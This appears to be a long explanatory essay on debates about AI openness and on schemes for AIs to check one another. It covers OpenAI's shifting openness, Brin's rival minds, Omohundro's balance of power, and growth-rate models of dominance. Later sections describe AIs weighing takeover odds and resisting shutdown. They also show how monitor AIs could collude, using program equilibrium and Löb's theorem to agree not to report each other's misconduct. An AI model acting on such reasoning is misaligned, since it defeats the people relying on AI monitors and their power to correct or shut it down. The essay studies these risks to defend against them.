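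How bad this is depends on how quickly AI improves and how hard it is to control. If progress is slow and control is easy, many people will have similar AIs, and Alexander agrees that OpenAI's plan makes sense. In a hard takeoff, one AI would quickly go from roughly human ability to far beyond all rivals, so giving everyone a copy would not create a lasting balance. And if AIs are hard to control, nobody "has" the AI in the sense Musk and Altman assumed.

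Alexander also thought the danger of a monopoly was smaller than OpenAI supposed. If a company became, say, a quarter as powerful as the American government, he expected the government to step in. A company could avoid this only if its AI improved too fast for the government to notice, but in that case publishing the research would be reckless. This argument assumes that the government would see what was happening and want to stop it. A company that gained influence gradually might win over the officials responsible for restraining it.

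In his reply, *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2016) argued that AI is so complex that companies could easily capture their regulators unless the public knew what the AI was for. He most feared that AIs would subtly persuade people in ordinary conversation on behalf of whoever paid for it. He also asked how anyone would know that "Dr. Good" was good, and gave the example of Volkswagen, which used trade secrecy to misrepresent what its emissions software did.

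Hibbard answered the concern about Dr. Amoral by arguing that a hard takeoff was unlikely. He expected the first human-level AI to need computing power that only a few institutions could afford, and to use it fairly efficiently, which would leave little room for a sudden jump. An AI would also need time to learn about the world by interacting with it. He therefore expected a few large AIs rather than many roughly equal ones, and thought they would be hard to hide. So far, the most capable systems have come from a handful of companies.

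The following year, in *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means*, Hibbard (2017) refused to sign a widely publicised set of 23 principles for AI because they did not require builders to disclose what their systems were for and how they worked. He also gave more detail about how governments might find a secret project, proposing that they look for heavy use of processors, electricity and network capacity. A message signed "Bill", evidently written by Hibbard, had already suggested that monitoring or inspection could depend on the scale of a project's computing power (Bill, 2016).

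This is a better plan than relying on the public to read code, because it gives the job to an institution that can punish any wrongdoing it finds. But it is easier to find a large data centre than to learn what its owner is doing there, and a company with thousands of ordinary customers can attribute its electricity use to them. Hibbard also argued that publishing algorithms gives bad actors little advantage, since a better algorithm puts a developer only about a year ahead and data matters more. If he is right, publishing algorithms also does less to spread power than Musk and Altman hoped.

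### Three meanings of "open"

Alexander gave strong reasons against handing Dr. Amoral the plans, but none of them is a reason to stop outsiders from watching Dr. Good. He and Hibbard were partly arguing about different things, because "open" can mean at least three:

| Meaning | What outsiders get | How it could restrain a builder | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Published designs** | Research papers and source code | They can find faults and build rival systems | Careless or hostile people get the same designs |
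| **Visible conduct** | Knowledge of the builder's goals, plans, tests and uses of AI | They can expose misconduct to someone able to punish it | The builder may choose what to show |
| **Shared control** | A say in decisions, or a comparable AI of their own | No small group can act alone | More groups have to agree before anyone can stop |

A project can be open in one sense and closed in the others. A company could publish its code but hide what it uses the code for. An inspector could examine a laboratory's conduct without publishing its designs, and an elected government could run a secret project that voters had some control over but could not see.

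The campaigners did not separate these meanings. In March 2016, Goertzel, Hibbard and colleagues launched a petition for transparency about "what AI is used for and how it works" in *Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, and praised open-source development in the same article. Within days, the AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna objected in a discussion thread that Hibbard (2016) had opened, titled *Getting the word out about the petition*. She supported transparency about uses and workings but thought releasing the code of an advanced AI would be dangerous, especially before its builders had fixed the bugs.

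Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, later suggested a compromise in which builders could publish the part of the code that specifies what an AI is trying to achieve and withhold the part that makes it good at achieving it. The public could then check whether the goal reflected society's values. She also warned that it is hard to verify how much a company is really sharing. Even her compromise would require a way to confirm that the published goal was the one in use.

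The philosopher Nick Bostrom compares the kinds of openness in more detail in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*. He notes that even the most open laboratories could go much further, for example by running webcams and microphones all day so outsiders could follow research discussions and management meetings. That would be close to Brin's camera in the police control room. Bostrom thinks openness about safety methods is clearly good and openness about goals and governance is generally welcome. Openness about capabilities has mixed effects, because it helps society prepare but may intensify a race.

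Bostrom's main objection is to publishing science and code when advanced AI is near. If every developer has the same algorithms, the leader's advantage shrinks. Suppose a safety measure takes six months to design and test after the rest of the AI is working. A developer with a two-year lead can wait for it and still finish first, but one with a two-month lead would let a competitor go first. The same problem arises with a safety measure that makes the AI slower. Bostrom adds that a large enough pool of competitors will probably contain at least one willing to go ahead without safeguards.

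This risk can grow quickly as teams are added. If each team independently had a 5% chance of being that reckless, to use an invented figure, the chance that at least one of *n* teams is reckless would be 1 − 0.95ⁿ, or about 14% for three teams and 92% for fifty. Real teams influence one another, so the exact figures mean little, but adding teams makes it harder for everyone to hold back. *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, a later critical essay, applies the same reasoning to OpenAI, arguing that the laboratory became a close competitor to Google's DeepMind and, by sharing its results, made it easier for others to do the same.

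Bostrom agrees with Musk that openness probably makes it harder for one developer to monopolise AI, but he argues that who benefits depends on what limits progress. If the limit is computing power, sharing the algorithms favours whoever already has money and hardware. If only one last insight is missing, openness lets a small group add it to everyone else's work, which makes such a group more likely to gain control of the future.

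He also makes the many-eyes argument more precise. Developers get plenty of objective feedback about what their AI can do but much less about whether it is safe, so they can more easily fool themselves about safety. Outside critics should therefore help more with safety than with capability. This supports giving independent researchers access to a system, which a builder can do without publishing the code.

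### What became of the promises

Bostrom saw a problem with the compromise of starting open and closing later. A laboratory that can stop sharing at any time has not credibly committed to sharing the benefits of advanced AI, and that commitment was one of the main reasons to want openness.

OpenAI had kept the option not to share everything from the beginning. In the 2016 petition thread, Krakovna quoted one of its researchers as saying that the lab shared its work by default but had no obligation to share all of it, and that its name was in that sense "a misnomer". On a web page about open AI, Goertzel warned supporters that OpenAI had not committed to long-term openness.

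The programmer Simon Willison (2024) quotes an email in which Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's first research director, reasons much as Alexander did. Sutskever argues that if a hard takeoff occurs and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help someone unscrupulous with a lot of hardware. He concludes that it will make sense to "start being less open" as AI gets closer. He writes that the "Open" in OpenAI means that everyone should benefit from AI once it exists, and that it is "totally OK to not share the science". He still favours sharing everything in the short term because it helps with recruitment.

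By 2026 OpenAI was distributing AI very widely, but it sold access to its leading models and kept their designs secret. Users could not inspect or reproduce those models, so Altman's assurance that everything would be open source had lapsed. Hibbard was still asking AI builders to work in public view. According to the list of his writings in *The Reductionist Apocalypse*, *The New York Times* and *The Guardian* both rejected his 2023 article calling for transparent AI on the internet. In the entry for June 2025, Hibbard notes that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, was now advocating AI transparency too.

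## The idea that AGIs would keep one another in line

Watching AI builders helps only while people can understand what the builders show them. Once an AI is much more capable than its inspectors, they may not be able to judge whether its plans are sound or its explanations are honest. Brin and several AI researchers concluded that other AIs would have to do much of the checking.

### A superhuman AI as a society

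The title of roboticist Hans Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children* refers to intelligent machines as humanity's descendants. He expected them to overtake people gradually. In his 1995 essay *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, he wrote that the best robots cost as much as houses but had the intelligence of insects. He predicted several generations of general-purpose robots, each lasting about a decade, and thought machines would surpass humanity in about fifty years. On that timetable, people would have decades to work out how the machines should live with them and with each other.

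In a post for the Foresight Institute, J. Storrs Hall, a writer on AI and nanotechnology, says he can't think of an earlier or more influential account of this way of thinking than *Mind Children*. Hall argues that a superhuman AI would probably look, on the inside, like an organisation of human-level AIs, each of them a "society of mind", Minsky's term for a mind made up of many simpler processes. He thinks it doesn't help to treat the whole system as a single godlike entity. He says designers should instead learn how to make good individuals and good societies of them, which he compares to the problem parents have always had.

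If Hall is right, a designer could follow the example of human institutions and have one part of the system audit another. But the members of an organisation also work towards its goals. An accounts department can catch a dishonest salesman and still help the company cheat its customers. Similarly, good internal checks might only make an AI more competent at pursuing a bad aim. Restraining the AI from pursuing that aim would take someone outside the system with comparable power.

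### Brin's contending minds

Brin proposed such outsiders in an August 2009 blog post. The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, a think tank, carries the text as *The Real Reason to Ensure AI Rights*. It starts from the claim that everyone, including leaders, is deluded about something, and Brin assumes that AIs will be too. Logic and scientific self-doubt might halve a mind's errors or even cut them a hundredfold, but he thinks no mind can remove them all by itself. His remedy, as in his accountability arenas, is criticism by rivals. The same rivalry also keeps any one party from concentrating power, which people fear a runaway AI would do.

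Brin therefore thinks people would be most reassured to see "a great diversity of mega minds" holding each other to account under civil rules. He wants people to give AIs rights for the same reason. AIs that feel they have a stake in civilisation may join in its mutual criticism, and would be especially useful for exposing each other's delusions.

In Brin's city of cameras, anyone could check on the police, but in the 2009 post, ordinary people mostly watch powerful minds argue about things they can't follow. Brin says most citizens already experience science, policy and finance this way, and that the arguing reassures them. That description is fair, but in each of his accountability arenas, outsiders such as juries, voters or buyers help decide which rival wins. If people can't tell which AI is right, an AI may gain more by being persuasive than by being correct.

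Brin admits that voters are fickle and that media owners can mislead them. He expects future AI leaders to despair of human voters but thinks that truly wise AIs will keep deferring to them. People would then still depend on the AIs' wisdom and goodwill, a dependence that mutual accountability was supposed to reduce. AIs that catch each other's delusions also won't necessarily protect people, since two AIs could correct each other's factual errors efficiently while neither cared what happened to humans.

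Michael Anissimov, a writer on AI risk, replied that AIs wouldn't necessarily care about being invited to join. In the same Foresight Institute post, Hall answered that the scheme doesn't depend on gratitude, because the advantages of belonging to a civilisation are so great that AIs would have no other rational choice. That is plausible for an AI that needs what others produce, but one strong enough to seize those things, or to make them all itself, would have another choice. Hall's answer therefore works only if no AI is far more powerful than the rest.

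### Omohundro on strong and weak entities

Goertzel and Pitt attribute this condition to the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, who they say argued that populations of roughly equally powerful agents could reduce the risks of advanced AI. They cite the abstract of his February 2009 talk, *Creating a Cooperative Future* (Omohundro, 2009). It makes a somewhat different argument, about how weaker entities could survive alongside stronger ones.

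He begins with a single superintelligence that can redesign its own physical structure. With no rivals, it would make itself compact and energy-efficient. If two such entities come into conflict, each has a reason to make its structure so complicated that the other must waste resources sensing, representing and predicting it.

The weaker entity can keep this up because posing a problem is often easier than solving it, much as cutting up a jigsaw takes less work than putting it back together. Omohundro calls the resulting stalemate "Mutually Assured Distraction". It uses up resources on both sides, so both have an incentive to make peace.

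This argument rests on the mathematical assumption that P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems have answers that can be checked quickly but not found quickly. That assumption is not quite enough, because it implies only that hard problems exist. A weak entity also needs a quick way to generate them, together with solutions it can use itself. Cryptographers rely on the stronger assumption that such a method exists. Omohundro says only that the asymmetry "appears to allow" some range of weaker entities to coexist with stronger ones.

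Coexistence also doesn't guarantee accountability. A weaker AI might defend itself against a stronger one and still be unable, or unwilling, to protect people from it. The defence also involves the weaker AI making itself unreadable, which is the opposite of what Brin wanted.

Omohundro's second argument for cooperation comes from game theory. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if they cooperate than if both betray. If they play a known number of rounds, perfectly rational players will betray each other in the last one, since neither can retaliate later. Knowing this, they have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

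However, players with limited computing capacity can escape this logic. They can agree to exchange a pattern of signals so complicated that following it leaves them too little memory to count the rounds, and to punish any player who gets the pattern wrong. This too works best between players with similar limits, because a player with enough spare capacity could follow the signals, keep count and betray the other at the end.

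In the slides for the talk, Omohundro comes much closer to reciprocal accountability. He wants entities to monitor each other and groups of them to enforce the rules. The rules must limit how much power any individual can have and prevent certain kinds of collusion, meaning cooperation against the people or AIs that the rules protect. The members therefore have to enforce rough equality, which Omohundro doesn't assume will arise by itself.

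He compares the arrangement to the immune system, which restrains cancer, and to the police and courts, which restrain criminals. The arrangement could also fail the way the immune system does when a tumour escapes it for long enough to kill the body.

Omohundro's list includes "punishing non-punishers", which addresses a problem that Olken found in Java, where villagers tended to leave it to others to complain about poor roads. AIs might do the same when one of them misbehaves. If the group penalises members who do nothing, each has its own reason to act. But such penalties make any rule easier to enforce, including a bad one, and Omohundro notes that some social contracts go against the preferences of every member.

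He also proposes ways for AIs to prove things about themselves, such as source code they can choose to reveal and monitoring that provably collects only what the rules specify. These would let AIs at peace hide less than they would need to in a conflict. But he thinks people would need AIs to design such systems, and would first have to trust those AIs.

In a keynote at Oxford in December 2012, Omohundro again argued that entities of different power could coexist, and added that physical versions of cryptography would help maintain the balance of power. The abstract is on his website, Self-Aware Systems. He also said that agents that want little except to survive and cause destruction would be particularly hard to bargain with. Mutually Assured Distraction gives an agent a reason to make peace only if the agent would rather spend its resources on something other than conflict.

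### Goertzel and Pitt's community of AGIs

The seventh of Goertzel and Pitt's nine proposals is to create a "mutually supportive community" of AGIs. If the members share roughly similar ethics and one of them starts to behave badly, the others will be able to correct it.

This is quite different from Brin's plan, though both involve many AIs. Brin wants diverse AIs to compete, because a rival is more likely to notice an error and has a motive to expose it. Goertzel and Pitt rely instead on cooperation among AIs with similar ethics, because they will agree about what counts as misconduct. This agreement makes it easier to organise a response to one deviant member. But it is little help if the shared ethics are wrong, and the group might then even "correct" the only member that behaved well.

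Goertzel and Pitt consider the objection that a community of AGIs is really one AGI with a community inside it, which is close to what Hall said about superhuman AI. They reply that the difference is real if the AGIs live among people and consistently present themselves as separate entities. Separate identities would let people compare what different AGIs told them, but wouldn't guarantee that the AGIs reached their views independently.

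Goertzel and Pitt think AGIs would correct each other better if they could easily inspect one another's minds. The ideal design would be something like Cyc, a long-running project to write down common knowledge as logical statements using one standard set of concepts. One copy of Cyc could easily read another's reasoning. But most AGI researchers doubted that a system built entirely this way could reach advanced AGI with the computing power available.

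Goertzel's OpenCog mixed explicit logic with networks that are harder to read. Each copy would learn new concepts from its own experience, and some of these might have no simple equivalent in words or in anything two copies had both perceived. Goertzel and Pitt planned a mechanism called Psynese to translate one copy's thoughts into another's mental language, but in 2012 nobody had implemented it.

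Such a translator would have to be accurate even when an AGI had a reason to mislead it, and Goertzel and Pitt don't explain how to ensure that. The leading AIs of 2026 are also neural networks, which are much harder to read than Cyc's logic. However, researchers have begun testing whether one AI can catch another's misconduct by reading its written reasoning.

Goertzel and Pitt also imagine AGIs spread across many volunteers' computers, where somebody might try to corrupt the system by feeding it false knowledge. They compare this with BitTorrent, a file-sharing network whose programs guard against users who take without contributing, and with Bitcoin, which secures payments without a central bank. Such networks depend on most of their members following the rules. Goertzel and Pitt think it would be extremely unlikely, though possible, for one individual to take over enough of a very large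 network to matter. Their view is reasonable if each individual controls a tiny share, but much less so if one member can grow faster than the rest.

They concede that a society of AGIs is no protection if one member goes through a hard takeoff while its ethics change, because the others would be "left impotent". They hope that a fairly uniform community could still mount an "immune response" before the deviant AGI gained control of the others' resources, but that would depend on how fast the deviant grew.

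### How long rough equality lasts

An invented example shows how much depends on speed. Ten AIs start with one unit of power each, and AIs that join forces can simply add their power together. One AI doubles its power every month, while each of the others doubles every three months. After *t* months, the fast one has 2^t units and the other nine together have 9 × 2^(t/3). The two sides are equal when

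2^(2t/3) = 9, so t = 1.5 × log₂ 9 ≈ 4.75 months.

By then the fast AI has 27 units and each of the other nine has 3. After that point, the nine can no longer overpower it, even if they all act together.

More generally, if there are *n* equal AIs at the start, the fast one doubles every *a* months and the others every *b* months, it outweighs all the others combined after

t = log₂(n − 1) ÷ (1/a − 1/b) months.

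The table keeps ten AIs and changes only the growth rates.

| Fast AI doubles every | Others double every | Fast AI outweighs the other nine after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 3 months | about 24 days |
| 1 month | 3 months | 4.75 months |
| 2 months | 3 months | 19 months |
| 12 months | 18 months | 9.5 years |
| 3 months | 3 months | never |

The first row resembles a hard takeoff, in which the other AIs would have little time to notice, let alone agree on a response. In the fourth row, the fast AI still wins eventually, but human institutions would have years to react.

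Adding more AIs helps surprisingly little. With a hundred AIs instead of ten, and the growth rates of the original example, the fast AI would outweigh all the others after about 9.9 months instead of 4.75. The others' willingness to act matters more. If only three of the nine would join in, the fast AI would outweigh them after about 2.4 months. A head start also shortens the time. An AI that began with twice the power of each rival would outweigh all nine after about 3.25 months.

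Omohundro's argument suggests that the example may be too pessimistic, because a defender may not need as much power as an attacker. If the fast AI needed four times the others' combined power to defeat them, they would have three more months. That would be useful, but if the growth rates stayed the same, it would only delay the outcome.

The example also treats power as a single number and assumes that growth never slows, although an AI could run short of chips, electricity or money. Its main lesson is that rivals need to keep growing at similar rates, because starting equal protects them only for a while.

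Goertzel and Pitt propose giving AGIs a strong built-in motive to consult people and other AGIs whenever they modify themselves, which would give those consulted time and warning. They accept that this would slow the AGIs' improvement. But an AGI without that motive would grow faster than those that had it, much as Alexander's Dr. Amoral gained by skipping the safety tests.

Goertzel and Pitt also discuss an "AGI Nanny", an AGI with the power to watch and police the human world and forcibly prevent anyone from creating highly advanced AGI too early. It would not be inclined to modify itself radically, and would give up control once people understood AGI well enough. An AGI Nanny could stop any rival from pulling ahead, but only by being more powerful than everyone else, so nobody could correct it. Goertzel and Pitt ask how it could come to power ethically, and what would happen if it behaved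 unpredictably.

### What a ranking of models can't show

Outsiders can't easily tell whether the leading companies' AIs are growing more capable at similar rates. Testers can rank released models by standard test scores, and if the lead kept passing from one company to another, that would suggest none was pulling away.

But a ranking can't provide the formula's inputs, because nobody knows how many test points correspond to a doubling of power. Power also depends on how many copies of a model a company can run and what money, computers and permissions it gives them. Two models with the same score could differ enormously in what they can do to each other.

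Rankings also cover only released models, and a company could use a stronger one internally for months without releasing it. If one AI began to improve much faster than its rivals, this would probably happen first inside the company that built it, where neither the public nor other companies' AIs could see it.

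## Objections to treating AIs like human rivals

AIs of roughly equal power could restrain one another, but they would also need a reason to, and the result would have to protect people. Brin based his confidence on both points on human history, in which rivals want similar things and depend on the same society. His critics doubt that this would be true of AIs, and some expect equally powerful AIs to join forces and leave people out.

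### Whether an AI would want to belong

Anissimov's answer to Brin, which Hall quotes in his Foresight Institute post, amounts to this argument:

1. Brin's plan needs AIs to care about an invitation to join society.
2. People care about such invitations because their ancestors evolved in social groups for millions of years, which left them with complicated motives about belonging.
3. Many possible minds lack these motives, and an AI will lack them too unless its designers study them closely and build them in.
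4. Inviting AIs to join therefore gives no assurance that they will behave like members.

The third premise looked stronger in 2009 than it does now, because today's leading AIs learn from enormous amounts of human writing and may pick up some social motives from it. But an AI that can describe loyalty perfectly is not necessarily loyal, so Anissimov's conclusion still holds.

Hall accepted most of this but rejected the first premise, since his reply relies on the advantages of membership rather than on a wish to belong. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* gives the example of gelada monkeys, which let Ethiopian wolves roam near them. The wolves are a natural threat, but the benefits of the arrangement outweigh the danger, and the two species don't need to like each other for it to work.

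### When cooperation pays better than attack

Whether membership is an AI's only rational choice depends on what it could gain by attacking. Omohundro argued that almost any goal gives an AI reasons to protect itself and gather resources, tendencies he called basic drives. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, replied that these drives are less threatening when an AI might defeat humanity but can't be confident of it. An AI with a lower chance of success is also less inclined to attempt a takeover.

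The comparison Shulman describes can be written as a condition. If *p* is the AI's chance of success, it will attack when

*p* × value of success + (1 − *p*) × value of failure > value of cooperation.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that success is worth 100 to the AI, failure 0 and cooperation 20. The AI will attack if its chance of success is above 20%. If people offered it terms worth 60, it would attack only if that chance were above 60%. Shulman suggests building AIs whose demands people could satisfy with few resources, and making credible commitments to narrow the gap between what an AI gains from cooperation and from successful aggression. An AI that wanted only a modest amount of computing power might get 95 from cooperating, and would then attack only if its chance of success were above 95%.

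Rivals help in this calculation because they lower the chance of success and can punish a failed attempt. Hall's reply therefore holds only until an AI grows strong enough to be sure of winning, or cooperation becomes a bad deal for it. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) describes one way cooperation could become a bad deal. People who think an AI is likely to turn on them have a reason to shut it down first. An AI that expects this has less to gain from cooperating, and if it could otherwise survive indefinitely, it has a lot to lose from being shut down.

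Even when cooperation pays the AI, people may not do well out of it. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, models people and an AI dividing one unit of resources. In the simplest case the AI doesn't care about people and gives them resources only in return for what they contribute. Its independence, θ, is the fraction of its output that it could still produce without them. If it works alone, it keeps everything but produces only θ of its full output. If it gives people a share *x*, it works at full efficiency with what remains. Cooperation therefore pays the AI only when

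1 − *x* > θ, which means *x* < 1 − θ.

People also need a certain share of resources to be as well off as they were before AI. In the version of the model that Mohseni uses for calculations, that share is 1/*s* if AI makes resources *s* times as productive in human hands, so people need a tenth if *s* is 10. Assuming that a tenth is also enough to keep people working, an AI with an independence of 0.6 could leave them up to 0.4 and still gain, so a deal is possible. An AI with an independence of 0.95 would give up at most 0.05, which is too little to keep people as well off as before.

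Competition between AIs doesn't remove this limit. Mohseni finds that AIs competing for human partners would raise the human share, but never above 1 − θ. Brin's competing AIs would do little to help people who had nothing left to offer them. Mohseni compares such people to horses and mules in the United States, most of which disappeared after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them.

People could also keep some leverage by being able to inflict losses on the AI in a conflict. But those losses would have to grow with the AI's output, or they would matter less and less to the AI. Without any leverage, people would depend on how much weight the AI gave human welfare in its decisions. With the figures above, that weight would have to be at least 61% for a fully independent AI that could turn all the resources into 10 units of whatever it wanted, and over 99% for one that could produce 1,000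 units. The exact percentages depend on how one measures the two sides' gains. The required weight also may not keep rising if the AI's appetite for resources has a limit, which is another reason to take seriously Shulman's suggestion about demands that take few resources to meet.

Mohseni assumes, rather than proves, that AIs will need people less as they improve. Some economists expect new kinds of human work to keep appearing. If they are right, Hall's reply could hold for a long time.

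### A rule against force

Brin wants AIs to compete "politely, and under civil rules". Such rules would have to forbid them to destroy one another or take whatever they want. But a designer who could make very capable AIs reliably obey even these rules would already have solved much of the problem that their rivalry was meant to address.

The best reply is that nobody would need to build obedience into the AIs, since the others would punish any that used force. Most people obey the law partly because they fear punishment. But somebody would still have to decide what counts as force. *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022), an essay on the case for recreating the American constitution's checks and balances with a variety of AIs, gives the example of waste heat. The heat from computers hardly matters at present, but with enough AIs it could raise Earth's temperature until biological life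 could do much less. No AI would have attacked anybody, and AIs could disagree about whether any of them had broken the rule against using force.

AIs could also correct each other's errors without caring about people. In the text that IEET carries, Brin hopes that they would care. He could answer that AIs would value people as extra critics who might notice mistakes that all the AIs share. That would give AIs a reason to listen to people as long as people can still follow the argument.

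AIs that care about people could still be dangerous to each other. Two AIs might both want to protect humanity but have incompatible ideas of what is good for it. Each may see the other as a threat to humanity, and an AI that is certain of its values could conclude that it has a duty to destroy its rival. People with incompatible religions share cities, partly because they know that a fight would harm them and that they might lose. Brin's scheme would need AIs to be similarly cautious.

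Despite these objections, it is still worth asking what political system could keep several imperfect AIs in check. If nobody can make a single AI reliably Friendly, such a system may be the best option left, and the claim that none could work needs an argument as much as Brin's proposal does. But people understand their own checks and balances poorly, as Brin's example of the Latin American constitutions suggests. Even the American system soon settled into two parties, and a society of AIs that split into two blocs would have far fewer independent critics than Brin imagined.

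### Whether one project would pull far ahead

Everything so far assumes that several AIs would have comparable power. Hanson and Yudkowsky debated that assumption in 2008 in a series of blog posts that later became a book.

Yudkowsky expected one project to get far ahead of all the others, because an AI that could improve its own design would use each gain in intelligence to find the next one. He thought this could produce a hard takeoff in weeks or even hours. He also thought a few deep insights could matter more than a large store of knowledge. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, he gives Bayes nets, a compact method for reasoning about uncertain causes, as a model of that kind of insight.

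Hanson thought that ability comes mostly from a great many modest improvements. No project makes more than a fraction of these itself, so it has to get the rest from others, and its own improvements leak out to them. He imagined a company called UberTool, whose tools would keep improving its other tools until it outgrew the world economy. He compared it with the laboratory of Douglas Engelbart, a computing pioneer who set out in the 1960s to build tools for building better tools. Engelbart's group invented the computer mouse, but it didn't leave the rest of the industry behind.

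Hanson and Yudkowsky disagree mainly about how much of its progress a project can make alone and keep to itself. Several companies have produced leading AIs so far, which fits Hanson's view better. However, people have directed most of that work, and Yudkowsky's argument is about what happens once an AI can do the research itself. If he is right about that stage, the AIs left behind could do little, as the growth example showed.

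Yudkowsky's case against relying on many AIs no longer depends on showing that a single AI would dominate. He and his colleague Nate Soares published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of its online supplement, they call it "a hard call" whether a single AI would dominate, but argue that people would be in danger even if none did.

### A bargain that leaves people out

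Yudkowsky had made this argument in *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 list of reasons to expect AGI to kill everyone. Point 34 imagines twenty superintelligences with different goals, living alongside humanity. To avoid fighting one another, they look for terms they can all accept. To rely on such terms, each party has to work out what the others will really do, and people can't reason reliably about a superintelligence's code. Yudkowsky concludes that the twenty will cooperate with each other "but not with humanity".

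Suppose, for example, that people own half of the world's resources and each of twenty AIs owns 2.5%. An AI that attacks another risks losing everything. All twenty would be tempted to agree to divide what people own instead, because each would double its holdings to 5% without fighting another AI.

Rivalry between AIs wouldn't necessarily stop them from coordinating at humans' expense. At the Berlin conference of 1884 and 1885, European powers that deeply distrusted each other agreed on rules for claiming territory in Africa, and no African state took part. *Cooperation with and between AGIs* gives the gentler example of cats, which have been surprisingly successful at getting people to feed them and pay for their medical care. But people also coordinate, through vets and social pressure, to have cats spayed, and cats have no way to take part in that decision.

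Hanson gives the best reply. According to Mohseni, he thinks a law that all parties accept matters more than the AIs' values, and that under such a law people could live on income from what they own. AIs might keep the law because they need it too. If nineteen AIs let the twentieth rob people because they are weak, the weakest AI has reason to fear being robbed next.

In the supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AIs could respect each other's property without respecting ours. Someone who sees a farmer take eggs from a hen doesn't think the farmer is a thief. Until fairly recently, people also kept agreements within their own culture while ignoring the property rights of people from other cultures.

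The comparison with hens works because the gap between hens and people is so wide that no farmer worries about being treated as a hen. If AIs came in every grade from roughly human ability upwards, a rule that excluded people would have no obvious stopping point, so the less capable AIs would have reason to fear being excluded too. This would protect people only if those AIs together had enough power to affect the outcome. Unlike hens, people also have the advantage of designing and training the AIs, and they can write the first version of the law. *Cooperation with and between AGIs* adds that AIs of roughly human ability probably won't be very good at making these bargains, because evolution selected people for understanding other people, and developers have less reason to select AIs for it. That might give people some time to negotiate.

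### Programs that can read each other

In point 35 of *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky imagines one AI that designs tiny machines and another that checks the designs. The designer secretly wants to fill the universe with staples, and the checker secretly wants paperclips. The designer could commit itself to giving half the universe to any checker that lets a dangerous design through. If the checker can verify this commitment by reasoning about the designer's code, it has no reason to report the danger. People couldn't join such a deal because they can't reason about the code that way.

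Game theorists have shown how the central step could work, even though this sounds far-fetched. Their idea is called program equilibrium. Suppose two AIs have each discovered the other's misconduct, and each must decide once whether to report it to people. In each pair of invented payoffs below, the first AI's payoff comes first.

| | Second AI stays silent | Second AI reports |
|---|---|---|
| **First AI stays silent** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
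| **First AI reports** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is the prisoner's dilemma again, with reporting as the betrayal. Both report and get 1 each, although both would have preferred that both stay silent. This is the best outcome for the people relying on them. Likewise, the prosecutor in the original story gets two confessions only when neither prisoner can trust the other.

Now suppose that each AI submits a program to make the choice, and that each program can read the other before choosing. One possible program stays silent if the other is an exact copy of itself and reports otherwise. If both AIs submit this program, both stay silent and each AI gets 3. If one AI switches to a different program, the other AI's program reports, so the AI that switched gets at most 1. Neither AI gains by switching, so silence is now stable, even though the game is played only once and nobody can retaliate afterwards.

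A deal that depends on exact copying is fragile, since one extra space in the code would ruin it. A sturdier program searches for a proof that the other will stay silent, and stays silent only if it finds one. Two such programs can both stay silent without either having to wait for the other, because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem. By this theorem, a formal system that can prove "if this statement has a proof, then it is true" can also prove the statement itself. Here the statement is "both programs stay silent". If it had a proof, both programs would find the proof and stay silent, so the statement would be true. The system can prove this conditional, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove the statement. Given enough time to search, both programs find the proof and stay silent.

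Mutual transparency can help AIs combine against the people who set them to watch each other. Goertzel and Pitt wanted AGIs to be able to inspect one another's minds to catch misconduct, but the same ability would let AGIs confirm each other's promises not to report it. People who rely on AIs to check each other need those AIs to stay suspicious of each other. In an arms race, by contrast, outsiders would usually be glad if the two sides could verify each other's promises. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* notes that political scientists often model arms races as a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides build weapons though both would be better off disarming.

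Program equilibrium shows that such deals are possible, not that AIs will make them. In the example, a pair of programs that always report is also stable, so the AIs would need some way to settle on silence. Each must also know that the code it reads is the code the other is running. *Cooperation with and between AGIs* lists this as a serious doubt, along with the likelihood that no simple formula will describe what an AI wants. It is also far harder to prove anything about the behavior of a huge neural network than about the programs in this example. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that AIs could redesign themselves to be easier for other AIs to verify, or jointly build a new AI that both trust to represent them.

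Developers could also try to make such bargains harder. The same 2022 essay summarises proposals by K. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology:

- Have several different AIs propose answers and several others criticise them, so that a single honest critic can spoil a conspiracy.
- Use fixed copies of each AI that remember nothing from one task to the next.
- Tell each copy only what it needs for its task, and little about its wider circumstances.

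A copy with no memory can't build a relationship with a partner, and one that knows little about its situation will struggle to work out what a bargain would be worth. The essay argues that the drawbacks of these limits are bearable, but that a typical developer probably wouldn't accept them without widespread concern about collusion. It gives a 50% chance, which is one person's guess, that Drexler's ideas would provide enough time to find a more stable solution. Extra critics also help only if they don't all fail together, which researchers have since begun to measure.

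### AIs as monitors

Yudkowsky and Soares are much less hopeful about such arrangements. *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, compares them to a few children trying to govern a city of sociopaths. The children keep a chest of treasure and reward anyone who informs on a plot. This may work until the sociopaths are able to seize the chest.

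Another objection is that monitoring poses a dilemma. A monitor has to be clever enough to see through the tricks of the AI it watches, but an AI that clever might betray people itself. The dilemma is real, but there may be a way around it in some cases. A bank's auditor can catch a fraud without being able to devise it, if the auditor sees the records and the fraudster has to keep a false story consistent. A weaker AI might catch a stronger one in the same way, as long as the gap in capability is not too large, but this argument doesn't show how large a gap is too large.

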